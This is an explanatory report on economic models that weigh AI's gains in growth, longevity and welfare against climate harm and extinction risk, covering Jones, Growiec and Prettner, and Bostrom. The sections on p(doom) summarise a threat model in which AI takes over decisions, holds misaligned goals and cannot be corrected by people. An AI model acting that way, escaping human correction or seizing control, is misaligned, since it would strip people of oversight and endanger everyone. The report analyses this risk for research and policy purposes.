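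*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, objects that both theories assume AI progress continues without interruption. That is a strong assumption, because the theories also predict growing disorder. Advanced AI needs chips, electricity, investors and paying customers, and a society with failing power grids and penniless consumers would be short of all four. The harms might therefore slow the technology that causes them. But this protection would be weaker against relative disempowerment, in which the economy keeps growing and nothing breaks down.

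### Harm that raises GDP

Some harms look like gains in the national accounts. If a company uses AI to manipulate people into spending more, its revenue counts towards GDP. Acemoglu illustrated the problem with figures from studies of social media. In his example, harmful new AI tasks raise GDP by up to 2 percent but lower welfare by 0.72 percent, a net loss of 36 cents for each dollar of revenue. Counting the 2 percent as a benefit would overstate the effect on welfare by 2.7 percentage points, about four times the productivity gain he estimated from AI, which was no more than 0.66 percent in ten years.

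People may pay for something that makes them worse off because everyone else uses it. A teenager might join a social network only because her friends have, and wish it didn't exist. The critic at Marginal Revolution doubts that AI is like this. He suggests that he uses the image generator Midjourney because it's fun, not because his friends do, and that many people likewise enjoy making songs with AI.

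The LessWrong post *contra acemoglu on ai* also objects that Acemoglu gives no evidence that AI's harms will resemble those of social media, and that he puts a number on bad new tasks but not on good ones. Both objections are fair. If good new tasks earned as much revenue as the bad ones and left people more than 36 cents better off per dollar, the total effect would be positive. Acemoglu left new tasks of both kinds out of his final estimate, so the 0.72 percent is best treated as an example of how GDP and welfare can move in opposite directions.

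### AI in a climate model

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, weighed AI's economic gains against one diffuse harm, climate change. They added AI to DICE-2023, a well-known model of how the economy and the climate affect each other, to create DICE-AI. In this model, AI raises productivity and automates more tasks. Data centres and the extra economic growth produce emissions. AI also helps cut emissions elsewhere and reduce the damage from a given amount of warming, for instance through better flood forecasts.

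They modelled two kinds of AI. With modest AI, comparable to earlier computers and communications technology, output per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year in the long run, whereas growth slows to 1.8 percent by 2100 without AI. With transformative AI, comparable to the Industrial Revolution, growth reaches 4.1 percent in 2100. If climate policy stays weak, modest AI adds 0.1 degrees to warming by 2100, and transformative AI adds 0.8.

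To separate gains from losses, Ye and his co-authors compare three worlds: one without AI, an ideal one in which AI brings its benefits but no extra warming, and one with AI and its full effect on the climate. The gain is the difference between the first two, and the loss is the difference between the last two. They express each difference as a permanent change in consumption, φ, by solving

$$\sum_t \beta^t\, U(C^*_t)\, L_t = \sum_t \beta^t\, U\big((1-\varphi)\,C_t\big)\, L_t$$

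where C is consumption per person in one world and C* in the other, L is population, U is the well-being that people get from consumption, and β discounts later years. A φ of 2 percent means that the second world is as bad as losing 2 percent of consumption in every year of the first. All the figures in the table are percentages of consumption in the world without AI.

| | Modest AI | Transformative AI |
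|---|---|---|
| Gain, with no extra warming | 7.6% | 87.2% |
| Climate loss with weak climate policy | 1.6% (21% of the gain) | 23.2% (27%) |
| Climate loss with a 2-degree limit | 0.8% (11%) | 2.6% (3%) |
| Climate loss with the best carbon tax | 0.3% (4%) | 1.0% (1%) |

AI's gains exceed its losses in every column, but this result depends on how much damage warming does. With the more pessimistic of two alternative damage estimates, modest AI under weak climate policy brings a gain of 14.7 percent and a loss of 15.6 percent, so the world would be better off without it. The gain is larger here because protection against climate damage is worth more. With the milder estimate, the loss is only 5 percent of the gain. Even with the pessimistic estimate, the best carbon tax cuts the loss to 8 percent of the gain.

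The figures for weak climate policy may also overstate the harm from AI. The world without AI has the best carbon tax and warms by 2.6 degrees by 2100, and the ideal world appears to have the same temperatures. With modest AI and weak policy, warming reaches 3.5 degrees, but DICE gives 3.4 degrees for weak policy without AI. If the ideal world follows the cooler path, most of the extra warming this century comes from weak policy, and the loss caused by modest AI is well below a fifth of its gain. That loss wouldn't be zero, because the gap that AI causes widens after 2100.

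Ye and his co-authors also assume that AI will achieve half of its potential for reducing climate damage by 2050. Without that help, the loss from modest AI under weak policy rises from 21 to 36 percent of the gain. Their model uses a single representative household, so it does not distinguish a farmer who loses her land to drought from an investor who profits from data centres. It also leaves out all other harms from AI, including lost jobs, manipulation and catastrophe.

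### Equal treatment

A fair tally measures AI's gains and harms from the same baseline, so it leaves out any warming, misinformation or economic growth that would have happened without AI.

A tally also has to count gains and harms over the same period. The model by Korinek and colleagues stops in 2030. A tally that ended there would include several years of savings from automated jobs, but almost none of the warming and probably none of the political effects. Comparing a century of harms with a decade of gains would be just as misleading.

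It is harder to hold benefits and harms to the same standard of evidence. Researchers can run a trial to see whether AI helps people write faster, but not to see whether a government still needs its citizens. If only trials count, most of the effects counted will be gains, because gains are easier to test. Research on AI and the environment already leans this way. O'Neill and colleagues cite a review in which over 80 percent of studies portrayed AI's environmental effects as positive, but most of those studies looked at specific uses of AI and neglected its economy-wide effects. The opposite mistake is to accept speculation about failing institutions while demanding proof of every medical breakthrough.

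One remedy is to keep two totals. The first would include only measured effects, such as time saved, wages lost and electricity used. The second would also include speculative harms and benefits, each with an explicit probability, so that the same standard would apply to gradual disempowerment and a cure for cancer.

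## How growth is traded against the risk of extinction

Even a complete and fair total of AI's gains would be a percentage of income, so comparing it with everyone's death requires an exchange rate between the two. The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked one out in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), and *American Economic Review: Insights* published a later version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). He asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

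### When to switch the machine off

Jones imagines an AI that people can run for as long as they like. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a hazard δ that the AI kills everyone. After T years of use, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, he lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount every year for ever. If death counts as zero, expected welfare is

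$$EU = e^{-\delta T}\cdot\frac{N}{\rho}\,u\!\left(c_0 e^{gT}\right)$$

where N is the number of people, u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year's consumption c, and ρ is the discount rate.

Running the AI a little longer brings a chance δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which adds g·c·u′(c) to well-being, where u′(c) is the well-being from one more unit of consumption. Use therefore pays as long as δ·u(c) is no greater than g·c·u′(c). Dividing both sides by c·u′(c) gives the rule:

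$$\delta\, v(c) \le g, \qquad v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

In this simple version, the result does not depend on how many people there are (N) or how much the future counts (ρ), because everyone who would lose by extinction would also share in the growth.

### What a year of life is worth

The term v(c) is the value of a year of life, in multiples of a year's consumption. American policymakers commonly value a life at around 10 million dollars, which corresponds to giving up about 1,000 dollars to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, 10 million dollars comes to 250,000 dollars per year of life. Annual consumption per person is about 40,000 dollars, so Jones sets v(c) at roughly 6 for the United States today.

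At that value, a percentage point of growth is worth at most a sixth of a percentage point of hazard, so an AI that raised growth to 10 percent a year would be worth switching on only if its hazard was below 1.67 percent a year.

As people get richer, v(c) rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The speed of the rise depends on the curvature of utility, γ, in the standard formula:

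$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \quad (\gamma \neq 1), \qquad u(c) = \bar u + \log c \quad (\gamma = 1)$$

Today's consumption is set to 1, and the constant ū is chosen so that v(c) equals 6 at that level. With γ = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and well-being can never exceed 7, compared with 6 today. Doubling today's consumption would raise v(c) from 6 to 6.7 with log utility, but to 13 with γ = 2.

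### Forty years or none

The table gives Jones's results for growth of 10 percent a year, about five times the normal American rate. He made up the two hazards to show how the model behaves.

| Curvature γ | Years of use at δ = 1% | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction | Years of use at δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
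| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

At a hazard of 1 percent, people should keep the AI running until v(c) reaches 10. With log utility, this takes a 55-fold rise in consumption, which is three times the rise in American income per person since 1870, and people should accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone to get it. With γ = 2, v(c) reaches 10 after consumption rises by 57 percent. At a hazard of 2 percent, using the AI would be worthwhile only if v(c) were 5 or less, and since v(c) is already 6, people should not switch it on.

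harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts measured values of γ at around 1.5. Jones doesn't tabulate that case, but his formula gives about 8 years of use, a 2.25-fold rise in consumption and a total risk of 8 percent.

Log utility also implies that a safer machine can be more likely to end humanity, because people would run it for much longer. If engineers halved the hazard to 0.5 percent, the best period of use would grow to 140 years and the total risk would rise to 50 percent. With γ = 2, the total risk would rise only from 4 to 5 percent.

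Since v(c) depends on consumption, rich and poor people should view the gamble differently. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption, and would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year for growth of 10 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8 percent. This assumes that the growth reaches the poorer person, which it may not. People also differ in γ. The slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), include the remark "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" with the 33 percent result for log utility.

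### From 0.66 percent to infinity

The same numbers can price a gamble that people take only once. If it succeeds, well-being rises from u(before) to u(after), and if it fails everyone dies. The gamble is worth taking as long as the chance of survival multiplied by u(after) is at least u(before), so

$$\text{break-even risk} = 1 - \frac{u(\text{before})}{u(\text{after})}$$

Jones doesn't apply this to small gains. The table shows this report's own calculations, which use Jones's value of 6 and treat each gain as immediate, permanent and equally shared.

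| Lasting gain in consumption | Break-even risk, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66% (Acemoglu's ten-year estimate) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 3% (the Dallas Fed's green line) | 0.49% | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| 18% (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Doubling | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Infinite | 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

For small gains, the break-even risk is roughly the gain divided by six, the value assumed for a year of life. The curvature hardly matters, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. People who disagree completely about whether to gamble on a singularity should therefore agree about how much risk is worth taking for a 3 percent gain, provided they agree on the value of a year of life. If that value were 12 instead of 6, the break-even risks for small gains would halve.

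A 3 percent gain would justify the superforecasters' 0.38 percent risk of extinction but not the AI experts' 3 percent. A 0.66 percent gain would justify neither. (Those estimates cover every kind of AI that people might build by 2100, including systems far more powerful than the ones behind the small gains.)

The figures for small gains are also somewhat too high, because they were calculated as if consumption would otherwise stay constant. If it grew by 2 percent a year anyway, and later well-being counted for 2 percent less each year, a 3 percent gain with γ = 2 would justify a risk of only about 0.2 percent. The justified risk is lower because people who are already richer benefit less from an extra 3 percent and have more to lose.

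At the bottom of the table, the acceptable risk depends on γ, the curvature of utility. With γ = 2, infinite consumption raises well-being from 6 to its limit of 7, which justifies a risk of at most one in seven. With log utility (γ = 1), well-being has no limit, so any risk short of certain death is acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that much of the economic literature uses values of γ above 1.

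Philip Trammell, another economist, has objected that the limit may rise as people invent new products. Even the richest person alive a thousand years ago couldn't buy antibiotics. If AI creates goods that nobody can buy today, one in seven is too low.

### Longer lives

Jones includes one such good, a longer life, in a fuller version of his model. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. If humanity survives, either growth rises to 10 percent a year or consumption immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

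| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption now justifies only 7.1 percent with γ = 2, half of one in seven, because people would have grown richer without AI. (The 2025 slides summarise the results for γ = 2 or 3 as "2% or less", which fits the 1.9 percent but not the 4.9.)

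Longer lives make far more difference to this trade-off than infinite wealth. Extra consumption has sharply diminishing returns, but an extra year of life brings a full year of well-being. Longer life is also measured in the same units as the danger, since dying of cancer and being killed by AI are both deaths. In the simple model, a person's prospects depend only on the sum of ordinary mortality and the risk of being killed by AI.

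Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year (net of births), and the death rate adds another 1 percent, so a steady flow of well-being is worth 1/0.02 = 50 times its annual amount. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5 percent and raises that value to 1/0.015 ≈ 67 times the annual amount. The break-even risk from this change alone is 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent. This accounts for most of the total break-even risk, and the extra consumption accounts for the rest.

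So for anyone with γ of 2 or more, the case for a large gamble depends much more on medicine than on wealth. It also depends on an assumption that favours AI. In the model, consumption keeps growing without AI but the death rate stays at 1 percent for ever. If ordinary research, or narrower and safer AI, could double lifespans a few decades later, the gamble would gain only the years in between. (Bostrom later made life expectancy central to his own model of when to build superintelligence.)

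### People who don't exist yet

A lower discount rate gives future generations more weight. When Jones lowers it, the extinction risk worth taking for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. This is because distant generations would be rich even without AI, so they would gain little from getting there sooner but would still lose everything if humanity went extinct.

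If AI also halves the death rate, lower discounting has the opposite effect, and the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent. This is partly because the model keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones checks the logic in a simpler world, where the same number of people are born every year and everyone has the same fixed lifespan. Doubling that lifespan doubles the number of people alive, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a risk of extinction of up to 50 percent to achieve this.

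This result depends on counting a larger population as better in proportion to its size. harsimony shows how much this assumption matters by letting AI raise population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. With proportional counting, the acceptable risk rises from 30 percent in the original model to 52 percent. If extra people count for less as the population grows, it is 36 percent under one formula and 8 percent under another. The 8 percent figure is especially fragile because it depends on how the formula scales today's population.

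Another limitation Jones points out is that his planner treats the death of a tenth of the population as being as bad as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. The two are equally bad for a selfish individual, but many people feel that extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk. They have a good reason, since humanity could recover from the loss of a tenth of its members. The model leaves out this recovery because births stay proportional to the surviving population.

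### Waiting for a safer machine

In the fuller model, people must either adopt AI permanently or never adopt it. Tom Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of waiting. He first makes a smaller change to the simple model, letting consumption grow 2 percent a year when the AI is off. This shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15 when utility is nearly log, growth with the AI on is 10 percent and the hazard is 1 percent. The effect is small in most of his other cases.

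He then considers a six-month pause before people deploy an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a hazard of 1 percent a year. The pause lowers the hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. This raises welfare only if curvature is low and either the future counts for a lot or the hazard falls to 0.9 percent. The largest gain is 3.27 percent in the value of the future, while the losses are around 0.4 percent.

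People with high curvature are more cautious, but they have much less to gain from a safer AI because they would run it only briefly. By Jones's simple formula, a planner with γ = 2 would run this AI for five years at a total risk of 5 percent, so cutting the hazard by a tenth would lower that risk by about half a percentage point. A planner with log utility would run it for 80 years at a total risk of 55 percent.

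Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, assuming that the hazard falls by about 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. In his original table, a pause was worthwhile only where safety improved fast and either curvature or the discount rate was low. The best pause was five years in one case, which cuts the hazard from 1 to 0.6 percent, and 13 years in another, which cuts it to 0.27 percent. In August 2025 he added a note that, because of an error, his code had found the best pause among nearby options rather than the best overall. In the corrected results, a pause is worthwhile in additional cases.

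Such an error is easy to make because, if a short pause lowers welfare and a long one raises it, a search that starts from zero and takes small steps will stop at zero. The original table is therefore not good evidence that cautious planners should never wait. The model also assumes that waiting alone makes AI safer, but Houlden says that a pause would need to come with investment in safety.

### Large gains and large dangers together

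Jones observes that AI seems most likely to pose an existential risk in the same possible futures in which it greatly raises living standards. An AI that only drafts emails, for example, would neither cure cancer nor take over the world.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI becomes powerful enough to raise consumption tenfold, and that AI of this kind has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. Otherwise AI adds 3 percent to consumption and kills nobody. The overall risk of extinction is then 2 percent. With γ = 2, a tenfold gain justifies a risk of 13 percent, so someone who compares the tenfold gain with the 2 percent risk would go ahead. But the tenfold gain comes only with a 20 percent risk, which is more than it justifies.

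The weaker AI is worth having, since it adds 3 percent at no risk, and the danger of the powerful AI is not a reason to reject it. If people build whatever turns out to be possible, expected well-being is 5.98, slightly less than the 6 they have today. If they build the weaker AI but not the powerful one, it is about 6.03. To stop in time, however, they must recognise a dangerous system before they build it.

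Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a reason why explosive growth and extinction risk might go together. In their model, AI brings neither unless it takes over the important decisions in business and government. They expect human decision-makers to slow everything down if there is no takeover, but once AI has taken over, people can no longer correct it.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, objects that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. He argues that even one that cared nothing for humans might trade with them or tax them moderately, much as a secure dictator has reason not to ruin his subjects. The worst outcome would happen only if people couldn't punish the AI or escape to a rival, and the AI didn't care about its own long-term income.

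If Thompson is right, the hazard is lower than many people fear, though the rule for trading it against growth stays the same. His argument is strongest where the AI needs something that humans produce. In the futures with the fastest growth, machines can produce everything themselves, so people would have little to offer and the protection he describes would be weakest.

### A much stricter answer

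Growiec and Prettner describe the path to extinction as four steps with probabilities p₁ to p₄. AI arrives that can do all valuable work better than people, it takes over, and its goals are misaligned with human interests. If the goals are good at first, it may still be unable to correct them when circumstances change. After a takeover, humanity is safe only if the goals are good and the AI can correct them, so the chance of doom is

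$$P_{\text{doom}} = p_1\,p_2\,\big[\,1-(1-p_3)(1-p_4)\,\big]$$

If every step has a 50 percent chance, the chance of doom is 19 percent and the chance of an AI-run world of abundance is 6 percent. If AI is instead certain to arrive, and has a 30 percent chance of taking over, a 30 percent chance of being misaligned and a 50 percent chance of failing to correct itself, the chance of doom is about the same, at 20 percent, but the chance of abundance is over 10 percent. The chance of doom alone therefore isn't enough to judge whether the risk is worth taking.

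They then ask how much risk a planner should accept for growth of 30 percent a year after a takeover. Their preferred case has a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent:

- an immediate, one-time risk of extinction is acceptable only below 0.28 percent (one passage in the paper has 0.0028 percent, which is a slip);
- certain extinction is acceptable only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover;
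- a risk that keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption is never acceptable.

The first two answers are closely related. At a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after year 196 carries 0.28 percent of the total weight. The planner tolerates extinction that is certain but far off because of this discounting, and a planner who cared equally about all generations would not tolerate it.

The 0.28 percent figure is far below anything in Jones's tables because Growiec and Prettner value a year of life much more highly than Jones's v(c) = 6. They measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, or 17 million dollars at Jones's 40,000 dollars a year. With γ = 2, it is worth about 47,000 years' consumption. Americans don't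 behave as if their lives were worth nearly that much. Using v(c) = 6 with the same growth, discount rate and curvature raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 to about 16 percent.

The result still shows that two models with the same utility curve can disagree by a factor of more than 50 if they start today's society at different points on it. Growiec and Prettner also warn that their model, like Jones's, uses the same γ to describe how people spread consumption over their lives and how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Nobody knows whether one number can describe both. They also suspect that a few political leaders and company heads with unusually low risk aversion will make the decision for everyone.

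### Paying to reduce the risk

People who can't or won't stop AI development can still spend money to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner estimate that a planner with log utility would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The estimate assumes an economy growing by 30 percent a year, so even with that sacrifice, people would be back at today's level of consumption in seven years.

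The planner would give up at least 10 percent even to remove a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a 1 percent risk of extinction fifty years later. Growiec and Prettner link this case to LeCun's estimate that the danger is under 0.01 percent. But their calculation assumes that the takeover has already happened, and the money removes a risk of about 2 percent.

These are the most a planner would pay for complete safety, which may not be for sale at any price. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) asks what is worth spending when money only reduces the risk. It begins with a rough calculation. At 10 million dollars per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. For comparison, the 2025 slides note that the United States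 in effect spent 4 percent of GDP, through lost economic activity, on a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent from Covid. (Whether that was the right amount is a separate question.)

The full model adds the effectiveness of spending. A society should keep spending until the last dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the extra safety is worth, which gives

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \cdot \delta \cdot \frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}$$

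Here s is the share of GDP spent on safety, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The one-time risk is δ. The last term is the discounted value of people's future lives, V, in multiples of a year's consumption, with β as the discount factor. For a deliberately low estimate, Jones takes η = 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a value of life of 180:

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

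or about 1.8 percent of GDP, more than 500 billion dollars a year for the United States. In most of the cases he tried, at least 1 percent of GDP was worth spending, even with no value placed on future generations.

The weakest input is η, which measures how much safety spending reduces the risk. A value of 0.01 looks very cautious, since doubling the budget would lower a 1 percent risk only to 0.993 percent, but nobody has measured the real effect. If η were actually 0.001, the amount worth spending would fall to 0.18 percent of GDP. Jones also considers 100 billion dollars a year easy to justify. He doubts that AI companies will spend enough on their own, because they don't bear the full cost of the risk, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue to subsidise safety work.

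### Impatience in the face of extinction

Under Jones's spending rule, a larger risk justifies more spending. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that people who take extinction more seriously have less incentive to prevent it.

The argument is that people discount the future, or give it less weight, partly because they may not live to see it. If they care about their descendants, their own deaths are less of a reason to discount, since their children will be there to benefit, but extinction would remove the children too. In a population of constant size, and with no other reason for impatience, a family that cares equally about its descendants would discount the future only by M, the annual chance of extinction. If M is 0.1 percent, a benefit fifty years away keeps 95 percent of its value. If people come to believe that M is 2 percent,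 the benefit keeps 36 percent, and long-term projects look less worthwhile, including projects to prevent extinction.

The two results differ because they concern different kinds of risk. In Jones's model, humanity faces the danger once and has a long future if it survives, so a higher risk makes prevention more valuable. In *The Paradox of Doom*, the danger returns every year. Preventing extinction this year is then worth less, because something else will probably cause it soon.

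Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a measure will lower the hazard, because they can then support it and still expect a longer future. At a constant hazard of 2 percent a year, humanity could expect to survive for 50 more years on average. Cutting the hazard to 1.9 percent would add less than three years, but cutting it to 0.1 percent would add 950.

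## How the cost of delay is counted

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If superintelligent AI could prevent those deaths, then delaying it to make it safer would also result in deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom uses a set of models to argue that people alive today could expect to live longer if someone built such a system fairly soon, even at a high risk that it kills everyone.

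Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The surgery might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will do so within months. In response to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

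His figure comes to 62 million deaths a year, about 0.76 percent of the 8.2 billion people alive. These deaths belong in the baseline because they happen without AI. They count toward the cost of delay only if AI would have prevented them, and only from the date its treatments would have reached the people who need them.

### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live for another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

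$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40$$

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that the chance of survival, 1 − x, has to be above 2.9 percent, so the break-even risk is 97.1 percent.

Most of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years of life, the condition would be (1 − x)·60 > 40, and the break-even risk would fall to 33.3 percent. That is still far above most of the estimates that experts give for AI killing everyone. (In Jones's model, too, longer lives justified much more risk than extra wealth did.)

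Bostrom's general formula also allows for better lives:

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\, m_1}{q_1\, m_0}$$

Here m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after it. If life after the launch were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 98.6 percent with the long lifespan and 66.7 percent with the short one.

These calculations use a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. Bostrom applies it to people alive today and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work.

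### How long to wait

A patient might put off an operation until a better surgeon is available. Bostrom's second model lets people wait in the same way while safety research makes AI less dangerous. If they launch after t years, the expected number of years that a person has left is

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0 t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The risk starts at p₀ and falls at rate r.

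Each extra month of waiting makes the launch a little safer, but some people die during that month. These effects balance when the risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

so the best policy is to launch once the risk is no higher than p\*. The table gives this threshold, calculated from Bostrom's formula, next to some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Fall in AI risk per year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
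|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years in place of the 31, but the paper's own formula gives 31.)

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting achieves so little that people should accept a 69 percent chance of extinction. If it falls by 90 percent a year, they should wait until it reaches 1 percent, which will happen within about two years. Long waits make sense only when the rate of progress is between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

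A short wait can still end in a very dangerous launch. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current level each year, the launch should come after almost nine years, when the risk is still 32 percent.

### Discounting and better lives

Most of the benefit in these models lies centuries ahead, so the results depend on how much people care about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5 percent as much as a year of life today. When the choice is between launching now and never launching, that rate alone lowers the break-even risk from 97 to 44 percent.

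Discounting usually makes people more willing to delay launch, because they have less to gain from a very long life and just as much to lose from dying soon. But it can make them less willing to wait if AI also makes life much better, because they then want the improvement sooner. The table shows the risk at which people should launch if safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year.

| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
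|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Twice as good | 18.9% | 24.7% |
| Ten times as good | 19.1% | 32.4% |

Even unlimited improvements in quality would raise the last figure only to 34 percent. Once the future looks good enough, people care mainly about living to see it, and they still have to weigh the risk of dying in a bad launch against the risk of dying before a good one.

### A death rate that is too high

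Bostrom's model overstates the cost of a short wait. To give people an average of 40 remaining years of life, it uses a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, more than three times the share of people who die each year. Real death rates are low for most of the population and rise steeply in old age. In his formula, every survivor gains the same 1,400 years, so the decision to wait a little longer depends on the death rate around the time of the launch.

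Suppose the death rate is 1 percent, which leaves some room for today's population to grow older, and AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. People should then wait until the risk falls to 8 percent, so the best delay is between eight and nine years instead of eight months. Ordinary deaths still count against delay, but the claim that only a brief delay is worthwhile looks much weaker.

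The best launch date also differs from person to person. With the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should accept a 48 percent risk, while someone with sixty years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 percent. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. If society gives extra weight to people who are worse off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best date is earlier. Some old people may still want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom expects such preferences to roughly cancel out, because young people also care about parents and grandparents who can't wait.

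### Hurry first, pause later

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system that could become superintelligent, when researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, several slower years, and very slow progress after that. In most of the cases he tries, the best pause at that stage lasts months or a few years. It can even be worth speeding up development beforehand to reach the productive period sooner. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

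The case for hurrying, like Jones's case for a large gamble, is weaker if medicine developed without superintelligence can lengthen lives. If people became confident that such medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI at roughly the risk of death they now face in less than ten years.

Bostrom does not claim that his models settle what governments should do. A forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks readers not to fixate on the numbers, and the paper says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It also lists many ways a pause could go wrong:

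- it comes too early, nothing bad happens, and people refuse to pause later when it matters;
- development moves to less cooperative countries, or to the military under a national security exemption;
- chips and algorithms keep improving, so that AI advances dangerously fast when the pause ends;
- a temporary ban becomes permanent.

He finds a pause more attractive when the leading developer chooses to give up part of its lead, because the pause would end when a competitor caught up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months long.

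### What people would accept

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is not persuaded by these disclaimers. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish calculations favouring a reckless policy and then say he never recommended it. The restriction surprised Häggström because much of Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the far future.

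Restricting a model to one group of people is a legitimate way to find out what follows for that group. The complaint is stronger against the slogan about harbours and berths, because Bostrom offers it as a possible practical conclusion before doing the other half of the analysis.

Häggström also argues that the models measure people's well-being and mostly leave out what people want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He adds that Bostrom never mentions consent, which is a large question in its own right.

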